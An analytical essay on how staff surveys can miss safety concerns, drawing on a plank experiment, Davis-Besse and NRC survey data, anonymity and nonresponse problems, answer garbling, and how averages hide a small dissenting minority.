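To measure how far what people say about raising concerns differs from what they do, researchers need a hazard, people who notice it, and a record of what those people say at the time. Real hazards are too rare and dangerous to study this way. *Walking the Plank* found that about three-quarters of academic work on speaking up about safety relied on reports from people themselves or their superiors. Noort, Reader and Gillespie designed the laboratory task described in that paper to address this problem.

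In the final version, 75 people, nearly all students, took part in what they believed was a study of creativity. Each spent five minutes thinking up uses for a plank and some blocks of wood. The instructions gave the plank's maximum load as 30 kg, although it could actually hold at least 125 kg. Participants then helped a research assistant try out ideas supposedly left by an earlier participant, one of which was a footbridge. The plank lay across two chairs, and the assistant made clear their intention to walk across it.

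Afterwards, 51 of the 75 said they had been concerned, and 25 of those 51 had said nothing. In an earlier version, in which the assistant only sat on the plank, 16 of the 28 concerned participants kept quiet. The researchers adjusted the task until roughly equal numbers spoke up and stayed silent, to make it easier to test what changes the balance, so these shares don't estimate how common silence is at work. The participants also had no job to lose, but the assistant was a stranger whom they had little reason to protect or trust.

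When asked a few minutes later whether they had raised a concern, 23 per cent of participants in the version with the seated assistant answered wrongly, mostly by claiming to have spoken up when they had not. In the final version, 19 per cent answered wrongly. False claims of having spoken up were again the more common error, but the difference could have been due to chance.

These experiments test only experience questions, under much easier conditions than a workplace survey, where staff have to remember a whole year. They don't measure the gap between intention and action, because nobody asked the participants beforehand what they would do. Even so, people are unlikely to predict their behaviour in an unfamiliar situation more accurately than these participants remembered theirs.

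The first version, with 129 participants, was closer to an ordinary questionnaire. After the task, participants rated themselves on three general statements adapted from an existing scale of employee voice, such as whether they had pointed out problems when they appeared. The ratings had almost no correlation with whether they had spoken up about the plank. This may be partly because half of the participants had received no warning about the plank's strength, and many of them saw no problem to point out. Even so, using the ratings to identify who had spoken up would have worked little better than guessing.

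A yes-or-no record also leaves out how people speak. Some participants shouted at the assistant to stop or blocked the way. Others remarked that the plank should be safe for a child, a comment the assistant could easily have missed. All of them could truthfully say they had raised the matter. *The sounds of safety silence*, a later laboratory experiment with 404 people, treats such partial withholding as "muted" voice. Someone who usually speaks this way will agree on a staff survey that they report their concerns, even though the softening starts with them, before any manager is involved.

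### Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking coolant had eaten away nearly six inches (15 cm) of the reactor vessel's head, leaving about a quarter of an inch (6 mm) of metal. Lochbaum writes that if this layer had given way, the accident could have been worse than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. The plant stayed shut for two years.

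Its operator, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), surveyed the workforce that August and compared the results with those of surveys from 1999 and January 2002. FENOC's *Davis-Besse Management and Human Performance Improvement Plan* (2002), a presentation to the NRC, gives the percentages of respondents who agreed with each statement. Some are below, with the statements shortened.

| Statement | Kind | 1999 | January 2002 | August 2002 |
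|---|---|---|---|---|
| I feel free to approach management with concerns | Willingness | 80 | 92 | 80 |
| I can challenge a management decision that is not cautious enough | Willingness | 48 | 81 | 70 |
| I can raise concerns without fear of retaliation | Expectation | 73 | 89 | 72 |
| Issues get the right priority, a thorough investigation and a timely resolution | Outcome | 59 | 70 | 41 |
| The plant deals with root causes | Outcome | 45 | 75 | 45 |
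| I have suffered retaliation or harassment for raising concerns | Experience | – | – | 7 |
| I know of such cases in my work group | Observation | – | – | 12 |

A few weeks before the discovery, 92 per cent of respondents felt free to approach management, the same figure that reassured Mara's board. They may well have answered honestly. In a 2003 letter that Lochbaum quotes, the NRC concluded that employees at Davis-Besse had raised issues and had seen them go unaddressed for long periods. At Millstone, by contrast, fear of retaliation had kept people quiet. A question about willingness to raise concerns might have detected the trouble at Millstone, but at Davis-Besse it could only confirm that the second step of the path was working, when the failure was at a later step.

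Responses to the outcome statements fit the NRC's diagnosis better. In August 2002, twice as many people felt free to approach management as thought that the plant investigated and resolved issues properly. Between January and August, agreement that staff could approach management fell by 12 points, while agreement with the two outcome statements in the table fell by 29 and 30. But in January agreement with the outcome statements was also high, at 70 and 75 per cent, so a board that relied on them would have had only a weak warning.

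At the bottom of the table, the 7 per cent who reported retaliation were 26 people, and 46 people knew of cases in their own group. A low percentage can be alarming on a question about experience or observation, even if the same percentage would be an excellent result for the share of people unwilling to report.

Workers' actions also diverged from their survey answers, this time in the opposite direction. While stated confidence was falling, staff filed formal problem reports at an annual rate of 5,700, compared with 3,478 in all of 2001. Reports to the NRC rose from 2 in 2001 to 25 in the first eight months of 2002, although outsiders made at least four of those. The plant was shut and full of inspectors, so there was more to find and more encouragement to report it. The rise still shows that people can raise more concerns while becoming less confident about raising them, so one can't be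 assumed to measure the other.

### Seventy per cent and sixty-nine per cent

The NRC's inspector general also surveys the agency's own staff every few years, and 2,981 people responded in 2012. Lochbaum (2015), in *Chillin' at the NRC*, compared the results with those from Davis-Besse and found them "remarkably similar". At the plant, 70 per cent of the workforce felt free to raise concerns with management, while 69 per cent at the NRC were willing to use its formal programmes for dissent. Lochbaum argued that the NRC, which had kept Davis-Besse shut until its culture improved, should treat its own problem as seriously.

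In FENOC's August 2002 results, however, 80 per cent of respondents felt free to approach management. The statements that scored 70 were about challenging a decision that was not cautious enough and using the plant's ombudsman without fear of reprisal. Some of the similarity therefore depends on which statement is matched with the number.

The NRC's 69 per cent answers a different question again. It concerns two procedures for people who disagree with the agency's position:

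- Under the non-concurrence process, an employee who formally reviews a draft document can refuse to approve it and fill in a form, to which the agency must respond in writing.
- The differing professional opinion programme is for disagreement outside such reviews, and for employees who are not satisfied with the response to a non-concurrence.

Both formal programmes put an objection on record, usually after conversation has failed, which is a much bigger step than walking into a manager's office. An NRC engineer who settles every disagreement by talking to the boss could answer no to the question about the programmes even though none of the engineer's concerns have gone missing. A Davis-Besse mechanic could feel entirely free to approach management and still not dare to contest its decision. The question about approaching management is about voicing a concern, while the question about formal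 programmes is mostly about what people do once a manager has blocked or rejected it. So even if the two percentages had been 90 and 40, that alone would not have shown that one workplace was healthier.

Other figures from the NRC survey need similar care. In 2012, 61 per cent of staff thought that people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. Lochbaum concluded that 39 in 100 did not believe this, but some of the 39 may have been undecided, as many were about the dissent programmes. His two accounts also conflict on the differing professional opinion programme. In 2015 he reported that 15 per cent of staff would not use it, and in 2017 that only 15 per cent would. The 2015 account is more plausible because it also says that a majority were willing to use the programme.

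At the NRC, questions about experience produced much worse results than questions about expectations. In 2012, 18 per cent of all staff believed that using the differing professional opinion programme would harm a career. Lochbaum reports that among people who had filed a non-concurrence in 2013, 75 per cent felt their performance appraisals had suffered, 63 per cent said they had lost out on work activities, and 25 per cent reported verbal abuse by managers. Those percentages could have come from as few as eight people, of whom six, five and two said yes, so they cannot support a precise rate of reprisal. But they come from people who had used the process, whereas most of the 18 per cent were guessing.

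### The case for asking the same question every year

Defenders of willingness questions can accept most of this and still reasonably argue that the answers show change over time. If people overstate their willingness by about the same amount each year, the error cancels out when an assessor compares two years. Suppose that 90 per cent of staff say they would report a concern and 60 per cent really would. If the first figure drops to 80 and the exaggeration stays at 30 points, the second has dropped to 50, so the survey has correctly measured a 10-point fall. This is one reason why Worthington and colleagues advise organisations to repeat the same survey every year or two, since even small wording changes can shift the answers unpredictably.

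Davis-Besse provides some evidence that repeating survey questions can show where to look for problems, and that interviews can then supply the reasons. FENOC's *Human Performance Meeting* (2003) reports further surveys in March and November 2003. Across four groups of questions, favourable answers had risen from between 51 and 67 per cent in August 2002 to between 79 and 88 per cent. But answers to several questions had become less favourable since March in some departments, including operations and quality assurance. FENOC interviewed staff in groups of six or seven and learned of long working hours and of events during a plant test in which the schedule had seemed to come before safety. Quality assurance staff felt that management did not fully value their observations. The NRC (2004) judged FENOC's survey tools appropriate but wanted the decline explained, and in August 2004 it completed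 a special inspection of the company's response.

The weak point is the assumption that staff exaggerate by the same amount in each survey. In 2003 everybody at Davis-Besse knew that restarting the plant depended partly on convincing the NRC that the plant's culture had improved. Staff who wanted it to restart had a motive to answer favorably, and a rise in the scores could have reflected that motive as well as better management. A fall is more believable in such circumstances because it goes against the respondents' interests.

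Scores improved between 1999 and January 2002 on all 13 statements for which FENOC gave results from both dates, some by more than 30 points. Workers then found a hole that had taken a long time to form, and the scores fell only after that discovery. A company that relied on the earlier trend would have had less reason to worry with each survey.

The survey trend is therefore worth checking against what people do. NRC draft guidance suggests looking at whether the problems that matter most for safety are found by the plant's own staff, by an outside inspector, or only when equipment fails. FENOC adopted a version of this and set a restart target that its own people should identify at least 80 per cent of problems. If staff say they are increasingly willing to report while outsiders find a growing share of the problems, the survey is probably wrong. However, the comparison lags because an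 unreported hazard is counted only after someone else finds it or something breaks.

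## Anonymity, candour and who answers

The board at Mara's company also assumed that staff answered candidly, and that those who answered resembled those who did not. Both assumptions become doubtful if staff fear that someone can trace their answers to them. They may stay out of the survey, skip the sensitive questions or change their answers, according to *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias*, a study of health surveys. An assessor can count missing questionnaires and blank answers, but cannot tell an altered answer from a candid one.

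### Anonymous and confidential surveys

A confidential survey, unlike an anonymous one, lets the assessor link each answer to a person, but the assessor promises not to reveal who said what. Microsoft says surveys in Viva Glint, its employee survey tool, are not anonymous because anonymity would prevent employers from getting accurate breakdowns by group and combining results across surveys. Some Glint surveys are not confidential either, and show the employer who gave each answer.

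Other systems are harder to classify. MaRS, a Canadian innovation centre, describes some surveys on its staff platform as anonymous. However, the software turns each person's account into a coded key so that it can send reminders and stop anyone answering twice. MaRS says it keeps no list linking accounts to answers. But the same account must always produce the same key, so if a system stored keys next to answers, anyone able to repeat the calculation for the whole staff list could match answers to people. Employees cannot check whether their answers could be matched to them, so they have to trust whoever set the system up.

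Personal links create a similar problem. 1KA's *How to Ensure Anonymity in an Online Employee Survey?* advises employers to avoid them, since respondents may notice, and to store identifiers and answers in separate databases. *Assessing Nonresponse Bias by Permitting Individuals to Opt Out of a Survey* (Lewis, 2020) describes the US government's Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, which uses them anyway. Personal links let the organisers remind only the people who have not yet answered.

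A confidential survey can help an assessor detect filtering in a way that an anonymous one can't. If the assessor can link each person's answers across years, they can check whether the people who feared retaliation last year have since left the company.

### How people are identified anyway

Employees can be identified even if a survey leaves out their names. If a company of 1,000 asks for department (20 options), length of service (5), grade (4) and sex (2), there are 800 possible combinations, or just over one person for each. Many employees will share a combination with others, but the only senior woman in a department will be identifiable. Some employees protect themselves by leaving these questions blank. *Attitudes of demographic item non‐respondents in employee surveys* found that, in a German company, people with low commitment and a poor opinion of leaders were more likely to do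 so. Any breakdown by department therefore loses some of the most critical answers.

A comment's content can also identify its writer. If Mara writes that a relief valve opened late in 3 of 40 tests, her supervisor will know who wrote it, because few people have read the test records. An assessor can remove the details before passing the comment on, but senior management needs them to understand the hazard.

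Writing style has recently become a more serious risk to anonymity. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models single texts and asked who had written them. The models had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. The private test set was 15,136 unpublished, anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time.

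The model was much more successful with people it rated as familiar. It identified none of the reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar, but was right on 76 per cent of reviews by those it rated as most familiar. It also did worse on short texts, identifying the authors of 14 per cent of recent stories under 500 words and 43 per cent of those over 4,000. A well-published researcher who writes a page is therefore at risk of being identified by this method, but a mechanic who has never published anything is probably safe writing two sentences in a comment box.

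An employer also has a staff list and years of everyone's emails, advantages that Desai and colleagues withheld from the models. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), models asked to pick the author of a short scientific text from a few candidates in the same field were right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for human researchers. Neither study used comments from staff surveys, so the risk for those comments is uncertain. An assessor can reduce it by having software reword comments before any manager sees them. When Desai and colleagues did this to a set of private reviews, two models' success rate fell from about 41 to about 15 per cent.

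### Minimum group sizes

To protect people in small teams, survey providers hide the scores of any group below a minimum size. Perceptyx, a survey company, typically sets the minimum at 5 people. The FAA used 8, and the US federal survey uses 10.

Hiding one score is not always enough. Suppose 10 people in a department of 24 say they feel free to raise concerns, and all 10 are in a team of 20. A manager who sees both results can work out that none of the other four said so. Microsoft (2024) therefore suppresses some additional scores to prevent this. A minimum group size doesn't help when everyone gives the same answer, though. If all eight members of a team say they are afraid of their manager, the manager knows what each of them said.

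The rule also hides evidence of filtering. Those four people may be the only ones who understand a particular hazard, but if the company publishes results only for a division of 200, their answers lower its score by only 2 points. A larger team can also fall below the minimum if people are too afraid to answer. If only 4 people in a team of 12 answer, the manager may see a notice about insufficient data, and senior management may see nothing. Publishing each team's response rate, without its scores, would at least show where people are not answering.

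Assessors can also combine several years of answers, or group similar small teams, such as all the night shifts. Either way, they learn that a problem exists somewhere in the group, but not where. An outside assessor who can see the hidden scores can use them to decide where to hold interviews, but the survey is then confidential rather than anonymous.

### Does anonymity change the answers?

Several older studies found that people disclose more when nobody can identify them. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, tested this in a randomised trial and got less clear-cut results. They posted a questionnaire about abuse, combat and mental health to 324 male veterans of the 1991 Gulf War who had applied for disability benefits. It came from a hospital of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which pays those benefits,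 so the men had some reason to care who could read their answers.

The researchers varied how they tracked replies. One group's questionnaires carried a visible code. A second group had a number only on the return envelope, which staff separated from the questionnaire on arrival. The third group returned unmarked questionnaires and posted a separate card to say they had done so.

| | Code on questionnaire | Number on envelope | No identifier |
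|---|---|---|---|
| Replied | 56% | 63% | 62% |
| Reported sexual abuse | 15% | 33% | 14% |
| Reported childhood physical abuse | 57% | 59% | 76% |
| Had used the department's mental health care in the past year | 54% | 65% | 33% |

Reports of sexual abuse peaked in the middle group, but they should have risen from left to right if privacy simply made people more candid. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that each arrangement attracted different people. The last row supports this, since it comes from official records and not from the men's answers. The groups had only 61 to 69 respondents each, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Money affected response more clearly than privacy did, with 68 per cent replying when offered $20 and 53 per cent when offered $10.

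Griggs, Berzofsky and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 9,673 people, in a web survey about sexual assault. Greeting people by name raised the response rate but otherwise made little difference. None of these respondents was answering an employer's questions about their own boss, so staff may well be more sensitive to whether a survey is anonymous. Still, an assessor can't assume that answers are honest because a survey is labelled "anonymous", or that the survey with the most reports is the most accurate.

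### Who does not answer

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who do not answer a survey differ from those who do. It can be large even if every respondent is honest. If 50 of 1,000 employees are afraid to report a concern, and 30 per cent of them answer the survey compared with 70 per cent of everyone else, the company receives 15 + 665 = 680 answers, a respectable response rate. Only 15 of the 680, or 2.2 per cent, say that they are afraid, but the true figure is 5 per cent. Assessors often correct for nonresponse by giving more weight to under-represented age groups or departments, but this would not help much here because personnel files do not record who is afraid.

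Some evidence suggests that unhappy staff are less likely to answer surveys. In *Employee attitude surveys*, Rogelberg, Luong and colleagues studied 194 employees from a wide variety of organisations. Those who would refuse a survey request were less satisfied with their supervisors, less committed to the organisation and more inclined to quit. However, *Employee Surveys Administered Online* found that military and civilian workers who completed a climate survey held similar views of their organisation to those who did not.

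Both findings could be right, because people who forget a survey differ from people who refuse it. If most non-respondents were just busy, the averages will be roughly accurate. But a small group that refuses on purpose could still include many of the people holding back a concern.

Lewis tried to find out directly why people refuse. In 2017, the organisers of the US federal survey gave about 112,000 employees a link for declining to take part, on condition that they gave their main reason. The most common answers among the 485 who declined were:

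| Main reason for declining | Share |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the results to change anything | 29.2% |
| Concern about confidentiality | 24.0% |
| Too busy | 15.2% |
| Too many surveys | 10.3% |

The top two reasons are close to those people give for not raising concerns at all, which are that nothing will change or that they may suffer for it. A survey can therefore miss the same people who stay silent at work. However, the 485 were fewer than 1 per cent of those in the experiment who did not take the survey, and people who click on a link to decline may feel more strongly than people who ignore the email. Lewis found that the 485 resembled other nonrespondents in traits such as gender and supervisory status, although they tended to be older. This doesn't show that both groups had the same reasons. In a 2004 follow-up, 47 per cent of nonrespondents said they were too busy and only 7 per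 cent mentioned confidentiality, but that question was open-ended, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

Almost every staff survey leaves out people who have already left. The federal survey also leaves out anyone with less than six months' service, who might notice things that colleagues have grown used to. Departures can make a workplace look healthier. If 40 of 1,000 employees are afraid to speak up, and 15 of them resign and are replaced by newcomers who are not yet afraid, the proportion falls from 4 to 2.5 per cent. Assessors can survey recent leavers separately. Leavers no longer risk dismissal, although some still need a reference and others may be bitter about how they left.

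### Answers that staff can deny

Anonymity fails if somebody breaks the promise or guesses the writer. Another approach is to make each answer harmless even if it leaks. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a method that they call hard garbling, which works as follows:

1. The assessor tells staff that the software will record a certain share of "no" answers, say 20 per cent, as "yes". It never changes a "yes".
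2. Each person answers the question, for example "Have you held back a safety concern in the past year?"
3. The software changes some of the "no" answers at random and saves only the result.
4. The assessor, who knows the share but not which answers changed, calculates how many people really said "yes".

For instance, if 1,000 people answer and 4 per cent have held back a concern, 40 say "yes" and 960 say "no". The software changes 192 of the 960, so it records 232 people, or 23.2 per cent, as "yes". In general, if the true share is *s*, the recorded share is

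*s* + 0.2 × (1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.8*s*.

The assessor therefore subtracts 0.2 and divides by 0.8:

(0.232 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.04, or 4 per cent.

If the file leaks and Mara's manager finds a "yes" next to her name, that probably isn't her real answer. Only 40 of the 232 recorded "yes" answers, or 17 per cent, are real. A recorded "no" is always real, but it wouldn't harm her.

This method gives a less precise estimate. If the 1,000 are a random sample of a larger workforce, the margin of error (at the usual 95 per cent level) is about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for direct questions that everyone answers truthfully. The true figure could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 7. But if only a quarter of those who have held back a concern admit it when asked directly, the direct survey will put the figure at 1 per cent with a margin of 0.6 points, a range that excludes the true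 figure of 4 per cent.

Most of the extra error comes from chance variation in how many answers are changed. The assessor can avoid this by choosing exactly 200 of the 1,000 people in advance and recording their answers as "yes" whatever they say. By Boudreau and colleagues' formula, the margin then falls to about 1.4 points. They warn that this version protects people less well if the data leak. The assessor can't learn much about a team of five from either version.

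### The experiment in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues tried the method with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose senior managers wanted to hear from workers. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from two factories outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct or garbled questions. They also varied whether interviewers asked workers to name their team and supervisor, and whether interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust.

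| Harassment by supervisor | Worker had used a factory channel to report it | Direct question | Garbled question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The first column shows what the company could have learned from its own complaints system, according to workers who answered directly. In the plainest version of the interview, with direct questions and no attempt to build trust, the rates were 9.9 per cent for threats, 1.5 per cent for physical harassment and 1.8 per cent for sexual harassment. Garbling, which lets workers deny the answer they gave, raised these rates by 45, 290 and 271 per cent respectively. In this factory, neither friendly conversation nor collecting less information by leaving out the questions about teams had a statistically significant effect overall.

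Nobody knows the true rates, so the increase counts as progress only if the additional reports were honest. Boudreau and colleagues considered whether workers might be making false accusations to get a supervisor's job, but the effect was not consistently stronger among those with enough schooling for promotion. The interviewer's assurance that the system made it "safe to report an issue" might by itself have prompted the additional reports. In that case, workers should also have been franker when interviewers later asked everyone directly about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave, but they were not. The researchers still regard the matter as unsettled and suggest a trial with the same wording in which the software guarantees only one "yes" in 100.

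The researchers had to discard all 101 interviews conducted by one interviewer who did not follow the procedure for entering garbled answers. They also estimated that where one worker on a team reported sexual harassment, the chance that a second did was only 8 per cent. A company that acted only on complaints from at least two people would therefore have missed most cases. However, the estimate covers only about seven workers per team, so the researchers may not have interviewed every victim.

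The effect could be weaker for safety concerns than for harassment. A worker whose supervisor has hit them knows what happened, but Mara may doubt that three late openings amount to a concern. Garbling also addresses only the fear of being identified, so it gives an employee who thinks nothing will change no more reason to answer "yes".

### Lists and dice

A list experiment is an older way to hide individual answers. The assessor gives half of the staff four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have held back a safety concern". Each person reports only how many of the statements are true for them. Averages of 1.50 and 1.54 would suggest that about 4 per cent of staff have held back a concern. But the harmless statements add a lot of noise. With 500 people in each half and answers that typically vary by about 0.9 around the average, the margin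 of error would be about 11 points, which is far too wide to measure a figure of 4 per cent.

In another method, randomised response, respondents roll a die in private and, for example, say "yes" on a 1 or 2 and tell the truth on any other number. Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence that people often ignore the instructions in both randomised response and list experiments and give the safest answer. If few people say "yes" when they roll a 1 or 2, each "yes" becomes more incriminating, and others become even less willing to say it. Garbling avoids this because the software adds false "yes" answers even if every employee says "no".

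One advantage of the die is that respondents control it themselves, so they don't have to trust any software. Boudreau and colleagues accept that it may be the better choice for a one-off survey by an organisation that respondents have little reason to trust. If staff suspect that managers can read the survey database, an outside firm would probably have to run the garbling.

### Asking a follow-up question

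If a garbled survey shows that 4 per cent of staff have held back a concern, the board still does not know which hazards are involved or whom to ask. For the same reason, Boudreau and colleagues could ask workers who reported harassment when questioned directly whether they had also complained to the factory, but could not ask the garbled group. They say that such uncertain reports may justify sending a manager on a training course but not dismissing the manager. A garbled "yes" would also be unlikely to persuade a chief executive to postpone filling a tank.

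Ordinary anonymous comments contain more information, but nobody can ask the writer to explain them. TINYpulse's *Why Anonymous Employee Surveys Fail & What to Do Instead* recommends private messaging through an outside provider, a service TINYpulse sells. In a typical two-way channel, the writer submits a comment and receives a random code, which they can use later to log in, read questions and reply without giving a name. An assessor could ask Mara which valve she means and how late it opened, and tell her what senior management decided and why.

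This works only if Mara logs in again and the provider keeps no record of her device. Each reply also narrows down who she could be, and once she has named the valve and the test dates, her supervisor would recognise her immediately. The assessor can partly protect her by keeping the messages away from her managers and requesting the test records for every valve in the plant, so that the request does not point to the one she named.

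## Measuring a dissenting minority

Even if everyone who replies to the survey at Mara's company is candid, and those who don't reply are merely busy, the board still needs the third premise. This is the premise that a high average is evidence about the few who hold a concern. It fails in cases of minority dissent, where a small share of staff hold a concern and most see no problem.

### Eight people in 2,000

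The company has 2,000 employees, and eight of them, including Mara, know that the relief valve sometimes opens late. The survey asks everyone to rate the statement "The company deals properly with serious hazards" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If 60 per cent of staff reply, the company gets 1,200 answers, about 5 of them from the eight. Those five choose 1. The other 1,195 respondents have never seen the test records, and their answers average 4.2. The overall average is

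(1,195 × 4.2 + 5 × 1) / 1,200 ≈ 4.187.

Five people who think a tank may burst have lowered the score by 0.013. If the company rounds its scores to one decimal place, the change disappears. Reporting more decimals wouldn't help much, because if answers typically vary by 0.8 around the average, the score moves by about 0.015 depending on which 1,200 people happen to reply.

People with something to fear may also be less likely to reply. If each of the eight has only a 20 per cent chance of replying, the chance that none of them appears in the results is

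0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17.

Interviews don't solve the problem if the assessor picks people at random. With 40 interviews, each employee has a 2 per cent chance of selection, so the chance of reaching at least one of the eight is

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15.

Suppose eight of an organisation's 2,000 employees are worried about a valve. An investigator who picks employees at random would need about 166 interviews for an even chance of reaching at least one of the eight, and about 500 for a 90 per cent chance. The person reached also has to mention the valve. If each of the eight would do so only half the time, 40 interviews have about an 8 per cent chance of uncovering the concern.

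### When a divided unit counts as agreeing

Researchers who study safety climate know that an average can hide a disagreement. Before they report a unit's average, they often calculate an agreement index called r_wg, which O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, describes as probably the most widely used measure of its kind. For a single question, it is

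r_wg = 1 − s²/σ².

Here s² is the variance of the unit's answers, which is roughly their average squared distance from the mean. The benchmark σ² is the variance expected if people answered at random, with every option equally likely. With five options, it is (5² − 1)/12 = 2. The index is 1 if everybody gives the same answer and 0 if the answers are as scattered as random ones. By custom, a unit that scores at least 0.70 counts as agreeing.

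Take a unit of 100 people in which 95 answer 4 and 5 answer 1. The mean is 3.85, and

s² = (95 × 0.15² + 5 × 2.85²) / 99 ≈ 0.43,

r_wg = 1 − 0.43/2 ≈ 0.78.

The unit passes, and the assessor reports a respectable 3.85. Seven people could have answered 1 before the index fell below 0.70.

A longer questionnaire makes the cut-off even easier to pass, because the version of the index for several questions rises with the number of questions, even if the answers are just as scattered. Suppose that 21 people in the unit answer 1 to all ten questions and the other 79 answer 4. The index is then about 0.77, so the unit counts as agreeing even though a fifth of its staff strongly disagree with everything. The cut-off also has little justification. O'Neill traces it to what amounted to a phone call, and doubts that the inventors of the index meant anyone to apply it so strictly.

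The index can fall below zero in a deeply split unit. If half the staff answer 5 and half answer 1, it is about −1. Its inventors treated negative values as sampling error and recommended resetting them to zero, but later researchers pointed out that such values indicate two opposed camps, which an assessor would want to know about. Another variant divides the unit into subgroups and pools the agreement within each. In the unit of 100, the 95 agree perfectly with one another and so do the 5, so the pooled index would be 1, and the assessor would learn of the disagreement only from the split into subgroups.

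Some researchers treat disagreement as a finding in its own right. *Effects of Consensus on Leader–Member Exchange (LMX) Within Nursing Teams* describes two approaches, both from Chan. One requires agreement within a unit before its answers are averaged, while the other measures the spread of the answers. Studies of safety climate call a low spread a "strong" climate, but they seldom report the spread. According to *Patient safety climate profiles across time*, a study of Swiss hospitals, researchers almost always reduce individual ratings to means.

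Ginsburg and Oore (2015), in *Patient safety climate strength*, used answers from 442 care providers in 24 Canadian emergency departments to argue for reporting how much staff agree about the safety climate (its strength) as well as how they rate it on average (its level). This helps when a department is divided, say between nurses who trust the reporting system and doctors who don't. Excluding such a department because its staff disagree could remove the one that most needs attention.

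Measures of strength help Mara much less. In the company of 2,000, the five low answers reduce r_wg by about 0.02. More fundamentally, climate researchers look for perceptions that staff share, so they would treat five dissenters in a unit of 100 as noise. But the only people who know about a hazard may be those who read the test records.

### Reporting the lowest answers

The easiest remedy is to publish how many people gave the lowest answer. "Five people strongly disagree that we deal properly with serious hazards" would get a board's attention, whereas an average score of 4.187 would not.

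Some of the other respondents will also choose 1, because of a quarrel with a manager, a missed promotion or a misreading of the scale. If 3 per cent do, that adds about 36 people to the five, for a total of about 41. In a year when nobody knew of any hazard, the total would be about 36, typically varying by 6 either way by chance. So the board can't tell from the count whether a serious hazard exists. But there are few enough answers for the board to look into, provided that the respondents left comments or the assessor can contact them.

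### Asking first whether there was a concern

Assessors can first ask whether a person has had a safety concern, then ask the remaining questions only of those who say yes. This keeps the answers of people with nothing to report out of the average. The last question can be "Do you still think it could cause serious harm?"

If 60 of the 1,200 respondents say yes, Mara and her four colleagues make up 8 per cent of that group, compared with 0.4 per cent of all respondents. The last question is particularly useful because it separates resolved concerns from unresolved ones.

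A 2010 report by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, found that most employees who said they had disclosed wrongdoing or filed a grievance believed they had suffered for it, according to a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Most federal employees had done neither, so an average over the whole workforce would have hidden this result.

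With the narrower base, a percentage of 60 people is much less precise than a percentage of 1,200. Answering yes also already makes a respondent stand out. Garbled surveys protect such respondents by adding false "yes" answers, but that would make it impossible to detect anything as rare as 8 in 2,000.

The follow-up questions also have to go to the right people. In 2015, a survey of all NRC staff measured willingness to use the agency's two formal dissent procedures, the non-concurrence process and the differing professional opinion programme. According to a study by the NRC's Office of Enforcement, released with the agency's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), about 62 per cent were willing and about 15 per cent were not. Of the unwilling, 82 per cent said they feared negative consequences. The remaining 23 per cent were unsure, and nobody asked them why, although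 they outnumbered the unwilling.

The study also found that the all-staff surveys had never asked people whether they had suffered reprisal themselves, though they did ask about others. In 2015, 20 per cent of respondents said they had heard of someone who met with a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. That was roughly 500 people, since the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) gives the number of respondents as 2,561. When the Office of Enforcement asked around the agency for reports of reprisal, it found about five in three years.

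These two numbers don't necessarily conflict. A hundred people may have heard the same story, and most victims may never have filed a report. Questions about colleagues can pick up a case even if the person concerned doesn't reply, but they can't show how many cases there were. Asking everyone about their own experience as well would have narrowed the range.

### Looking where the knowledge is

Breaking results down by unit helps if the people who know of a hazard work together. Suppose six of the eight people who know about the valve are in a team of 20, of whom 12 reply. Three or four of the 12 will know about the valve, and the team's average will fall by nearly a point, while the company's will fall by 0.013. If the eight are in eight different teams, no team's average will fall by more than about 0.3.

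Grouping people by role can be more useful than grouping them by their place on the organisation chart, because knowledge of a hazard tends to depend on the work people do. The NRC's 2020 survey compared resident inspectors, who are stationed at nuclear plants, with everyone else. The inspectors were less favourable in 10 of 13 question categories, and by more than 10 points on management and on organisational change. The Office of Enforcement, which runs the dissent procedures, scored below the agency as a whole in all 13 categories, and significantly below it on safety. Both groups are small but unusually well placed to notice important problems, and the agency-wide scores would not have revealed either result.

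Small groups produce noisy figures, however. A team of 20 has to score about 20 points below a company average of 70 per cent favourable before the gap is statistically significant. The NRC's scientific staff scored below the agency in 12 categories out of 13, but only one of those gaps was significant. The opposite error is also likely, because a company with 100 teams can expect two or three to look significantly worse than average by chance. Minimum reporting sizes hide the smallest groups altogether. Low scores are also easy to explain away. When the NRC's finance office scored poorly in 2020, the consultants suggested that it might need extra attention, or that its jobs might not relate directly to safety.

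An assessor with a limited number of interviews can use most of them for experts and safety staff. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 employees design, test or run the tank, and that six of the eight are among them.

| How the assessor chooses 40 people to interview | Chance of reaching at least one of the eight |
|---|---|
| At random from all 2,000 | 15% |
| 30 from the tank group and 10 from the rest | 89% |
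| The same split, but none of the eight is in the tank group | 4% |

The improvement is very large if the assessor guesses correctly where the hazard is. The last row shows the result of a wrong guess, and a company that already knew where its worst hazards were would have less need of the assessment. Choosing some interviewees at random gives weak protection against a wrong guess. Asking each interviewee who else the assessor should talk to is probably better, because people often know which colleague is worried.

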